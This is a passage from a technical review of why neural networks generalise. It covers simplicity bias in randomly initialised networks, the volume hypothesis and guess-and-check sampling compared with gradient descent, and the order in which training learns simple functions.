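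The bound doesn't explain why networks are biased toward simple functions, because a prior that gave every table the same probability, 2^(-128), could also satisfy it.

### A proof for the simplest network

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that random weights bias a perceptron towards simple functions. A perceptron is a network with a single unit that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs yes if the sum is above zero. If the distribution of the weights is symmetric about zero, the number of inputs on which the perceptron outputs yes is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1, where n is the number of input bits.

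The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and considers all possible signs. For two inputs and weights of sizes 1 and 2, the signs give these results:

| Weights | Inputs with output yes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −2 | none | 0 |
| +1, −2 | 10 | 1 |
| −1, +2 | 01, 11 | 2 |
| +1, +2 | 10, 01, 11 | 3 |

Each choice of signs gives a different number. This holds for any number of inputs and any weight sizes, apart from coincidences of probability zero. All the choices are equally likely, so all the numbers are too.

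With 7 input bits, the perceptron therefore has a probability of 1/128 of outputting no on all 128 inputs, although this is just one of 2^128 possible tables. Seven of its functions output yes on exactly one input, and together they also have a probability of 1/128, so each averages 1/896. Many more functions output yes on about half of the inputs, but the total probability for each number of yes outputs is still 1/128. Individual functions with very unequal numbers of yes and no outputs, which the paper calls low-entropy functions, are therefore more likely on average. The paper also proves that adding ReLU layers strengthens this bias in very wide networks.

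Low entropy is only a weak form of simplicity. Copying the last bit is about as simple as a function can be, but it outputs yes on exactly half of the inputs and so has the highest possible entropy. The entropy bias also can't fully explain the 7-bit results, because the network's error still rose with Lempel-Ziv complexity when Valle Pérez and colleagues used only targets with equal numbers of yes and no outputs.

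### Ordered and chaotic networks

If every network has a simplicity bias, it is hard to tell whether good generalisation comes from the bias or from something else that networks have in common. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2023 paper, therefore changed the strength of the bias without changing the architecture. It did this by varying the spread of the initial random weights, σw, between 1 and 8. The network had ten layers of 40 units and a tanh activation function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

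In the ordered regime, where the weights are small, tanh is close to a straight line over the values that reach it, and each layer makes the signals from different inputs more alike. In the chaotic regime, where the weights are large, tanh acts almost like a switch between −1 and 1. Small differences between inputs then grow from layer to layer, so a deep network can give unrelated outputs for inputs that differ in a single bit. In the limit of infinitely wide and deep networks with infinitely large weights, all functions become equally likely. ReLU networks behave differently because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If the layers add no constants, scaling up all the weights therefore doesn't change whether the final output is above zero. In the team's measurements, σw hardly affected the prior of a ReLU network.

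The team trained networks with σw = 1 (ordered) and σw = 8 (chaotic) on 64 of the 128 entries, starting from 1,000 sets of random weights for each target. On simple targets, the ordered networks made far fewer errors on the unseen entries. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both kinds of network did poorly. The ordered networks most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the chaotic ones most often learned a more complex one.

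The chaotic networks failed on simple targets even though their prior still strongly favoured simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues estimate that at σw = 8 the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This bias was too weak to offset the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity increases.

Suppose there are about 2^K functions of complexity K, and random weights produce each one with probability proportional to 2^(-K). The number of functions grows as fast as the probability of each one falls, so random weights are as likely to produce some function of complexity 20 as some function of complexity 120. If the probability is instead proportional to 2^(-0.8K), the bias towards simple functions is weaker. A particular function of complexity 20 is still 2^80, or about 10^24, times as likely as a particular function of complexity 120.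 But there are 2^100 times as many functions of complexity 120, so random weights produce one of them about a million times as often as they produce one of complexity 20.

In the measurements, the total probability at σw = 1 was nearly the same at every level of complexity, while at σw = 8 almost all of it lay on complex functions. The difference remained after training on 100 entries of one target. In 10,000 samples, all the solutions from the ordered networks had a complexity below about 70, and all those from the chaotic networks were above it.

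### Predicting what training finds

Mingard, Rees and colleagues also used the prior to predict the outcome of training. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a function after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, which is the probability of the data given the function. If the learner must fit every training example, the likelihood is 1 for functions that do and 0 for all others, so the functions that fit keep the same relative probabilities as before.

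As in the proof of the Occam bound, a function with error rate ε fits m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. For an error rate of 10% and 64 examples, this is about one in 850. To simplify the calculation, the team grouped functions by complexity. For each level, they averaged this probability over the five functions closest to the target and multiplied the average by the level's total prior probability.

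Although the approximation is crude, its predictions matched the main features of the complexities that trained networks reached, for both values of σw and for several targets and training-set sizes. Using one or 50 functions per level instead of five made little difference. The test compared distributions of complexity, so it did not show that training finds each individual function as often as the prior predicts, or that trained networks follow the prior in general. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) draws the testable consequence that random weights should fit a training set after relatively few tries when the target is simple.

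The prior also gives a guarantee on error. The proof of the Occam bound works for any probabilities fixed before seeing the data, so P(f) can replace 2^(-s). Valle Pérez and colleagues used a related bound for convolutional networks trained on 10,000 images sorted into two classes. For handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the bound was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. For CIFAR10, the figures were 48.5% and 32.0%. These bounds assume that training picks among the functions that fit the data roughly in proportion to P(f), and they rely on an approximation that treats the networks as infinitely wide.

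For images, Mingard, Rees and colleagues could measure how changing the prior affected error, but they could not calculate the likelihoods. They trained tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR10 images, and found that error on new images rose as they increased σw or the number of layers. Randomising 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels made the target more complex and reduced the advantage of the ordered networks. These results resemble those for 7-bit functions, but they don't show that the same calculation would work for images.

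Changing σw is also not a clean test of Kolmogorov complexity. Chaotic networks separate similar inputs, so raising σw weakens any preference for functions that give similar inputs the same output, as well as any preference for compressible tables. The two 5-bit functions suggest that the difference matters. Their tables are equally compressible, but the function that the networks failed to learn has a sensitivity of 2, compared with 1 for the function they learned. (Sensitivity is the average number of input bits whose flipping, one at a time, changes the output.)

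### Which parts of a network produce the bias

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared untrained networks of many architectures. They gave each network random weights and computed its output on a regular grid of inputs, usually two-dimensional so that they could view the function as a greyscale image. They measured whether the image varied mainly slowly or rapidly, whether low-order polynomials could describe it, and how well a Lempel-Ziv compressor could shrink it. The three measures largely agreed.

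| Component | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU activation | Low complexity at any depth and weight scale |
| Activations similar to ReLU, such as GELU | Low complexity, rising slightly with depth and weight scale |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine activations | Complexity rises steeply with depth and weight scale |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer to a standard spread | Removes the effect of weight scale |
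| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Very low complexity at any depth |
| Gating, which multiplies internal values by one another | Complexity rises with depth and weight scale, even with ReLU |
| Width | No effect |

Teney and colleagues attribute the effect of residual connections to signals being able to bypass the nonlinear steps, which otherwise add complexity as they accumulate. They say width makes no difference because the contributions of the units in a layer average out. A wider network can express more functions, but giving it random weights doesn't produce more complex ones.

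Deeper networks do not always favour simpler functions, and the effect of depth depends on the activation function. Extra layers push a tanh network further into the chaotic regime. With ReLU, Teney and colleagues found that depth had almost no effect, while Valle Pérez and colleagues found that going from two hidden layers to five or eight shifted their 7-bit network towards simpler functions.

Teney and colleagues built a network without this bias. It adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies, with adjustable strengths and offsets, so that random weights favour no frequency over another. Its random functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but they found it practically useless because it has no bias towards any level of complexity. A trainable network therefore does not necessarily generalise well.

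Among ordinary architectures, the complexity of the random functions was strongly correlated with the complexity of the functions found by training. To test whether this was because training stays close to its starting point, the researchers started gradient descent from weights that encoded a complex function, in an architecture that favours simple ones. The trained network did not remain complex. They conclude that the architecture influences both the random functions and the trained ones. The scale of the initial weights did matter in the tanh experiments, but this is compatible with their conclusion, because large weights put a tanh network in a region where most nearby weights also give complex functions.

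Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, use attention, which multiplies internal values and should raise complexity. They also use layer normalisation and residual connections, which should lower it. To see the net effect, Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) from untrained copies of GPT-2, each with new random weights. The sequences were relatively compressible. Replacing the model's GELU activations with ReLU made them simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex, as in the smaller networks.

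Researchers have since tried to choose the bias deliberately. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) learned the shape of the activation function from data and found that, for some tables of real-world measurements, activations that favour more complex functions predict better than ReLU. The learned activations also worked in networks of other widths.

Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU, residual connections and layer normalisation became popular because they favour the simple patterns common in real data. The usual explanation is that they make deep networks easier to train. Both explanations could be true, and measurements on random networks can't show how much each influenced engineers' choices.

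## Whether gradient descent does more than sample good weights

Gradient descent starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each of which depends on the training data. It may still end up where most of the weight settings that fit the data lie. If so, it adds little to the prior over functions beyond finding a fit faster than repeated random draws would. Or it may be biased towards some fitting settings over others, in which case the prior explains only part of why trained networks generalise.

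According to the volume hypothesis, most of the weight settings that fit the training data, measured by volume, also generalise. If so, almost any method of finding a fit would find one that generalises, so gradient descent need not favour such settings. The hypothesis can only hold for some targets, since no setting generalises when the labels are random. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Ari Pakman, Lior Kreimer and Yakir Berchenko) therefore treats it as a consequence of simplicity bias, with good settings being plentiful when random weights already favour the target.

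### Guess and check

One way to test the hypothesis is to redraw all the weights at random until the network fits every training example. Chiang and colleagues named this procedure "guess and check" in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2022). The chance that it ends in a given region of fitting weights depends only on that region's volume.

Its error depends on p, the prior probability of the target function. Hitting the target takes 1/p draws on average, and the procedure stops no later than that, because the target fits the data. So it picks from a list of about 1/p functions, all drawn without looking at the data. As in the proof of the Occam bound, a function with error rate ε fits n examples with probability at most e^(−εn), so the list probably contains no fitting function with an error much above ln(1/p)/n. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce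 Non-uniform Bias*, proved a precise version. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is below ε once n exceeds

(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

Suppose p = 2^(-100), or about one in 10^30. Then ln(1/p) is only 69.3. With δ = 0.01 the other term is 15.9, so the limit on the error is 8.5% for 1,000 examples and 0.85% for 10,000. A target with this probability needs about as many examples as a 100-bit program does under the Occam bound.

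The same calculation works in terms of volume. The target occupies a fraction p of the weight space, and no training set rules it out. Functions with an error rate of 1% or more may occupy nearly all the rest, but those that fit all 10,000 training examples occupy, on average, at most a fraction e^(−100) of the space, which is about 20 trillion times smaller than p.

Guess and check needs few training examples, but it may take up to 10^30 draws on average, which is 40 trillion years at a billion draws per second. Experiments with it have therefore used only a few dozen examples.

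### Narrow teachers

Buzaglo and colleagues show that a particular function need not be extremely improbable in a large network, despite its many weights, if a much narrower network could produce the labels. In their main theorem, a narrow "teacher" network labels the data without errors, and the "student" network has the same depth but wider layers. Each of the student's weights takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability.

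The student computes the teacher's function if a few units in each layer copy the teacher's units and give zero weight to signals from the spare units. The weights that feed the spare units can then take any values, so they don't reduce p.

For example, a teacher and a student might each take 100 numbers as input and have two hidden layers, with 10 units per hidden layer in the teacher, 1,000 in the student, and Q = 16. The student has 1,103,001 weights and biases, but only 12,021 of them need particular values. So p is at least 16^(−12,021), and ln(1/p) is at most about 33,300. By the theorem, 667,000 examples are enough for an error below 5%, while a bound that counts all the student's weights requires 61 million.

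Most of the 12,021 values are zeros on connections from spare units. Fewer values have to be set to ignore these units if every unit has an adjustable scale. Setting a unit's scale and bias to zero switches it off, whatever its other weights are, provided the activation function outputs zero for an input of zero. In the example, this reduces the requirement to about 284,000 examples.

For real data, nobody knows how narrow the teacher could be. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how narrow it would have to be for their bound to match the 30% error of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. A teacher one-eighth as wide as ResNet18, with about 241,000 weights, would have to label every image correctly.

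With continuous weights, an exact copy of the teacher has probability zero. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) instead counts the weight settings close enough to a copy to give nearly the same outputs. For a teacher of width w and depth d and a ReLU student of width W and depth D, the resulting error bound scales as wdWD/n, apart from logarithmic factors. The student has roughly W²D weights, so the bound is useful when wd is much smaller than W.

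### Typical networks and wrong labels

When some labels are wrong, the target no longer fits the data, so Harel and colleagues construct a network that does by combining the teacher with a small network that memorises which labels are wrong. The memorising part needs about one binary weight for each bit of the seed in Manoj and Srebro's construction, plus terms that matter less as the dataset grows. The size of the combined network gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest interpolating network and a lower limit on the probability that random weights interpolate.

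If the labels are flipped at random and there is enough data, both the smallest network and a random interpolating one have the same error as Manoj and Srebro's shortest program. Sampling therefore leads to tempered overfitting too.

The theorem covers networks with binary inputs, weights of 0 or 1 and units that are either on or off. They need at least 16 layers, and the random network's width must grow faster than n^(3/4), where n is the number of training examples. The error bound also has an extra term, proportional to the number of units times the logarithm of the width, divided by n. For a million examples, n^(3/4) is 31,623. Sixteen layers of that width make the extra term about 7.6 if the hidden constant is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that size.

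All these results are about sampled weights. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that an algorithm that generalises badly must strongly favour a very small part of the fitting region. Gradient descent could favour such a part, or it could equally favour a small part that generalises better than usual.

### Comparing trained and sampled functions

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared training with sampling, function by function. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, computes each step from a small batch of examples. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell odd from even digits in 10,000 MNIST images. They did this a million times from different random weights. They counted two trained networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images, for which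 there are 2^100 possible sets of answers.

Guessing random weights and checking whether they fit 10,000 examples would have taken far too long, so the researchers instead drew a million functions from a Gaussian process. This statistical model describes the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights, and it lets researchers calculate the effect of the training data exactly.

The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under each method, and their probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for sampling. The team found similar correlations for pictures of clothing, film reviews and several variants of SGD. They concluded that the prior mainly determines what training finds, while the optimiser makes smaller adjustments.

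The test may exaggerate the agreement. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, with some images much harder than others. Two methods that have trouble with the same few images would then give similar probabilities to whole sets of answers, even if they disagreed about many images outside the 100. The calculation for sampling also treated the labels as the numbers +1 and −1 and favoured functions whose outputs on the training images were close to them, while guess and check accepts any output with the correct sign.

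### Guess and check with real networks

Chiang and colleagues avoided the infinite-width approximation by running guess and check on ordinary small networks with at most a few dozen training examples. They grouped networks by training loss, a continuous measure of how far the outputs are from the correct ones, adjusted for the size of the weights. Within a group, sampled networks had about the same test error as networks trained by SGD. They concluded that the architecture is the main reason networks generalise and that any bias from SGD is secondary.

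Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the way Chiang and colleagues initialised SGD. Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 small convolutional networks with each method, all of which fitted 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. The table gives average accuracy on new images, where guessing the digit at random scores about 50%.

| Method and random weights | Test accuracy (%) |
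|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8 |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues | 83.6 |
| SGD, standard smaller starting weights | 96.3 |

The size of the weights hardly matters for guess and check, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network doesn't change its answers. It matters a great deal for SGD, because large weights produce large outputs, which make the loss tiny by the time the network first gets all 16 images right. The steps then become so small that training practically stops. With smaller starting weights, SGD keeps changing the network after it fits the data and increases the margin, which is how far an image can change before the network changes its answer.

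Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted the training data, yet further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. If gradient descent only found typical networks that fit the data, training from one of them should not have improved test accuracy.

Varying the size of the network further separated the effect of SGD from that of the architecture. Wider networks generalised better after SGD, but guess and check performed about the same at every width and needed about as many draws, so the benefit of width came from SGD. Extra depth made guess and check worse and either hurt SGD or left it unchanged, which suggests that the effect of depth came from the architecture. These experiments used at most 32 training examples, and Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

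The comparison uses the simplest form of the volume hypothesis, in which a network fits the data if its answers are right by any margin. A sampler that also required a low loss would reject many of the barely fitting networks that guess and check accepts. But this difference in loss doesn't fully explain SGD's advantage. When Peleg and Hein stopped SGD after one pass through the data, its losses were in the same range as those of guess and check, and SGD still had higher test accuracy at equal loss.

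### Estimating how many settings generalise

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, required a low loss and reached the opposite conclusion. They used methods from molecular dynamics, which simulates moving particles, to estimate how much of the weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. Among weight settings with a low training loss, the most common test performance in many cases matched or beat that of carefully tuned SGD. They call this a "high-entropy advantage", since entropy in physics is the logarithm of the number of states. The advantage shrank as networks became wider, and it disappeared in one example.

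Gradient descent can do worse than sampling on some tasks. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) describes networks that had learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and then had to memorise new noisy data. Sampled networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, but networks trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, fell to about 75%. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* proposes that gradient methods can reduce the loss so fast that they trap a network in a solution that doesn't generalise, as rapid cooling turns a liquid into glass instead of a crystal.

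### Counting binary networks

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict between Peleg and Hein's results and those of Yang and colleagues. To test this, they needed to sample networks that fitted far more than 32 examples. They used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so that the volume of a region of weight space is the number of weight settings in it. They trained these networks to recognise all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

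The base network had one convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across an image, followed by two ordinary layers. It had 75,958 weights. A deeper version had a second convolutional layer and 76,282 weights, and a wider one had 151,862 weights. The training sets contained 30, 300 or 600 images.

The team wanted to know g(A, Q), the number of weight settings that get A training images and Q test images right. They estimated it with the Wang-Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through the weight settings and corrects its estimate of g as it goes:

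1. Flip the signs of a few weights, usually three to nine, and count the correct answers on all the training and test images.
2. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), using the current estimates, or always if this ratio is above 1.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the walk's current combination of A and Q by a factor f, which starts at 2.718. This makes the walk less likely to return there.
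4. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace f with its square root and start counting visits afresh.

Random moves often lead to a combination with many settings, but a high estimate of g makes the algorithm reject most of those moves. When the estimates are right, the two effects cancel and the algorithm visits each combination about equally often. The researchers stopped when the logarithm of f had fallen to 2^(-17). They ran several walks in parallel over overlapping ranges of accuracy and left out networks with more than five training errors. The slowest case took 645 hours and nearly a billion steps per walk.

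The counts of networks with no training errors peaked sharply at one test accuracy, so a network chosen at random from among them would very probably score close to that peak. The table compares this "sampled" accuracy with the average accuracy of trained networks of the same kind. GD is gradient descent using all the training examples at every step, and SGD uses small batches. All figures are percentages, and guessing scores 10%.

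| Examples | Network | MNIST: sampled | MNIST: GD | MNIST: SGD | Fashion: sampled | Fashion: GD | Fashion: SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
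| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

Training beat sampling in every case, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew, from between 17 and 30 percentage points with 30 examples to between 5 and 14 with 600. The gap was smaller at 600 examples than at 30 in all 12 comparisons (two datasets, three networks, two training methods), although in four of them it widened again between 300 and 600.

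For the base network on MNIST, sampling scored 18.5 points above guessing with 30 examples, and full gradient descent scored 48.7 points above it. With 600 examples, the figures were 65 and 78.5. A typical fit therefore achieved 38% of training's gain over guessing with 30 examples and 83% with 600. The accuracies of the networks that fit the training data also varied less with more data.

The gap narrows partly because it is measured in percentage points, which leaves less room for a difference as both accuracies rise. For the base network on MNIST, the sampled error was 1.7 times that of full gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The ratio also rose on MNIST and fell on Fashion-MNIST for the other two networks, so these experiments don't establish that gradient descent's preference becomes unimportant with more data.

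The table also suggests that the preference doesn't come from the randomness of small batches, which some explanations of generalisation rely on. Full gradient descent, which has no such randomness, did better than SGD in 16 of the 18 cases.

Pakman and colleagues argue that their result reconciles the earlier experiments, because Peleg and Hein used small training sets and Yang and colleagues used large ones. In their counts, which used training sets of intermediate size, the gap between sampling and gradient descent narrowed but was still present with 600 images. Differences other than the amount of data may also matter. Yang and colleagues counted weight settings with a low loss, while Pakman and colleagues counted every setting with no training errors and restricted the weights to two values.

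### From small binary networks to large models

The binary networks are useful because researchers can estimate the number of good and bad solutions instead of inferring it from what training finds. But each step of the walk requires testing the network on every image, and the method already took weeks for 600 examples. Three training-set sizes are too few to show whether the gap would close, level off or depend on the task at 60,000 examples, let alone at the size of a language model's training set.

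Binary weights may affect the comparison in both directions. The narrow-teacher proof uses zero weights to switch off spare units, but a network restricted to +1 and −1 has no zero weights, so sampling might do better with ordinary weights. Gradient descent is also at a disadvantage, because it can't make the fine adjustments it makes in an ordinary network. The training method adjusts continuous weights in the background but rounds them to +1 or −1 whenever it runs the network.

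Large language models differ in a more basic way, because their training usually ends before they fit every example. The guess-and-check theorems and the binary experiments describe weight settings with no training errors, so they don't cover the settings that this training reaches. Buzaglo and colleagues extend their bound to networks that make some training errors, but the extended bound requires many more examples when the target error is low. Pakman and colleagues say they do not aim to model large-scale training directly, and they leave other kinds of network to future work.

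## The order of learning, and simple functions that training misses

Unlike guess and check, gradient descent reaches weights that fit the data through a long series of functions, each a small change from the last. If it learns simple functions first, and later training adds to them without undoing them, the final network may generalise better than a typical network that fits the data.

### A linear classifier comes first

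Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's early success a linear classifier, which is essentially a perceptron, can explain. Comparing accuracies would not be enough, because two classifiers can both score 70% and be right about different images. The team instead used mutual information. I(F;Y) is the number of bits that the network's answers F reveal about the labels Y, and I(F;Y|L) is how much they still reveal to someone who already knows the linear classifier's answers L. The difference,

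μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L),

is the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier accounts for. If a network copied the linear classifier and flipped some answers at random, I(F;Y|L) would be zero and the linear classifier would account for everything.

The researchers trained networks by plain SGD on four yes/no tasks, three with images and one with artificial data. In each, μ stayed close to I(F;Y) until the network did about as well as the linear classifier. Until then, the network got little right that the linear classifier could not explain. On one task, telling the first five CIFAR10 classes from the last five, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's performance at the end of this first phase, compared with 31% for a random classifier of equal accuracy. The 80% is somewhat inflated, because several linear classifiers do equally well on this task and the researchers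 picked the one that best matched the network.

Later in training μ levelled off, and it did not fall even when the network fit every training example. A similar pattern held beyond linear classifiers. Convolutional networks of two, four and six layers each explained the progress of an 18-layer network on the same task up to a point, though the phases overlapped more. The six-layer network accounted for 72%, against 40% for a random classifier of equal accuracy.

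Nakkiran and colleagues also proved, for a simple case, that a classifier can memorise the exceptions to a rule without losing the rule. In their example, the rule is to predict the label from the first input number, which agrees with it most of the time. Each input also has a 1 in one of a huge number of other positions, chosen at random. With few training examples, hardly any two share a position, so a linear classifier can use these positions to memorise the examples that break the rule. If SGD starts close to the rule, the trained classifier fits all the training data and still follows the rule on new inputs, which rarely use the same positions. This depends on the starting weights, and the team could construct others from which SGD generalised badly.

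### Low frequencies and low-order statistics

We can write a function as a sum of waves, some varying slowly with the input and others rapidly. Networks often learn the slow waves first, which researchers call spectral bias. The mechanism is clearest in very wide networks whose weights barely move during training, where the error in each wave shrinks exponentially, but more slowly for rapid waves. If the error in a slow wave halves every 10 steps and the error in a rapid one every 1,000, then after 100 steps the slow wave's error has fallen by a factor of about 1,000 and the rapid wave's by only 7%.

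Neural networks can also learn lower-order statistics of their data before higher-order ones. For a class of images, the lowest-order statistics are the average values of each pixel. Next come the covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and then patterns that involve three or more pixels. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, showed mathematically that a single neuron uses means and covariances before higher-order statistics. They found the same order in convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on CIFAR10, including networks pretrained on ImageNet.

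In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested this by editing images from one class, such as airplanes, so that their pixel means and covariances matched those of another class, such as trucks. A network that relies on these statistics should classify the edited airplane as a truck. After about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the new class, where guessing would give 10%. The effect faded with further training. The team also generated artificial images with the means and covariances of a real class but no other structure. Networks early in training classified many of these correctly, even though people cannot recognise the CIFAR10 versions.

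For text, the low-order statistics are the frequencies of single tokens and of adjacent pairs. Belrose and colleagues generated random text that matched real text only in these frequencies, and gave it to copies of Pythia saved during training. Pythia is a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. The models' predictions were best very early in training for the single-token text and slightly later for the adjacent-pair text, both within the first few hundred steps, and then got worse until about step 1,000. The larger models later improved again, apparently because they had learned to infer the statistics from the earlier part of each sequence. Rende and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, report a similar progression from interactions among few tokens to interactions among many. *A theory of learning data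 statistics in diffusion models* (2026) extends the result to image generators.

These experiments give stronger evidence for the order of learning than for its cause. *Position* (2026), a review of research on training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks learn common patterns first, and that the common patterns in natural data happen to be the ones with low frequencies and low-order statistics. To tell whether networks learn these patterns first because they are simple or because they are common, researchers need targets whose structure they control, or a mathematical analysis of training.

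### From one saddle to the next

During training, the loss often stays flat for a long time, drops suddenly, and goes flat again. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain these stages by saddle points. A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions, as at the top of a mountain pass. Gradient descent moves very slowly near a saddle point. The paper measures simplicity by the number of effective units, which is the fewest hidden units the same architecture would need to compute the same function. The units are filters in a convolutional network and attention heads in a transformer.

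The explanation starts from two properties of wide networks. First, a wide network can contain a narrow one, for example by setting the spare units to zero. When the narrow network's weights are optimal, the gradient is zero for the wide network too. This point is usually a saddle, because using the spare units could still reduce the loss. Second, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and so stay identical, and in many architectures a unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero. A network that is effectively narrow therefore stays narrow until something disturbs it.

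Training from small random weights then goes as follows:

1. The network starts near the saddle where all weights are zero.
2. The weights grow at very different speeds, and one unit, or one direction shared by all units, outgrows the rest.
3. The network now behaves as if it had a single unit. The loss drops quickly while that unit fits as much as it can.
4. The network approaches the best one-unit solution, which is another saddle, and the loss flattens.
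5. One of the remaining small components outgrows the others, giving the network two effective units, and the cycle repeats until the network fits the data.

Step 2 differs between architectures. In a two-layer network without nonlinear units, the weights along each direction grow exponentially, at a rate that depends on how strongly inputs and outputs correlate along it. If the strongest correlation is twice the second and all weights start at 0.001, the second direction is still at about 0.03 when the first reaches 1. In a simplified attention layer, a weight's growth rate is closer to the square of the weight. If it equals the square exactly, a weight that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at time 99, when one that started at 0.008 is only at 0.038. The order of learning therefore depends on the data in the two-layer network, and largely on the random starting weights in the attention layer.

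Simulations confirmed two predictions. Adding attention heads shortened the flat stretches, because the largest starting weights were then closer together, while widening the linear network made little difference. When all the correlations were equal, the linear network skipped the intermediate stages.

The theory doesn't cover networks with large random starting weights, which put them far from the effectively narrow settings, and tanh networks probably don't follow the pattern in general, even from small weights. The analysis of growth rates covers only two-layer networks, although simulated deep networks often behave similarly. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved part of the deep case, showing that along the best path away from the first saddle, a single direction becomes increasingly dominant in deeper layers, by a factor of at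 least 2 in the sixteenth. The full trajectory is known only for much simpler models, such as the one in Pesme and Flammarion (2023), *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, where training starts with no input coordinates active and switches them on successively.

### Degree and staircases

For functions of bits, there is a natural measure of complexity that we can compute exactly. Write each bit as +1 or −1. The product of several bits is then a parity, since it is −1 when an odd number of them are −1. Every function of the bits is a weighted sum of such products in exactly one way, and its degree is the number of bits in the largest product that appears. Copying a bit has degree 1. The majority vote of three bits is

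(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2,

so it has degree 3. The weight of each product, called a Fourier coefficient, is the average over all inputs of the function times that product.

Degree alone does not determine how hard a function is to learn. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) compares z₁z₂z₃ with z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, where the z's are three unknown bits among d input bits. Both functions have degree 3, but the second is a staircase, in which each term after the first multiplies the previous term by one new bit.

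This helps because a hidden unit with small initial weights can learn the bits one at a time. The gradient for the weight on an input bit is an average of the target times that bit times the slope of the unit's activation function. At first the slope is nearly the same for all inputs, so only the single-bit term z₁ produces a sizeable gradient, and the weight on z₁ grows. The slope then starts to vary with z₁, which lets the term z₁z₂ contribute to the gradient for the weight on z₂, because z₁z₂ times z₁ times z₂ is always 1. That weight grows too, and once the slope depends on both bits, the weight on the third grows in the same way.

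When the target is z₁z₂z₃ alone, the network has no simpler term to learn first. The gradient for each of the three weights is proportional to the product of the other two, which start at a size of about 1/√d, where d is the number of input bits. For a product of k bits, the gradient is therefore of order d^(−(k−1)/2), which is one thousandth when d = 100 and k = 4.

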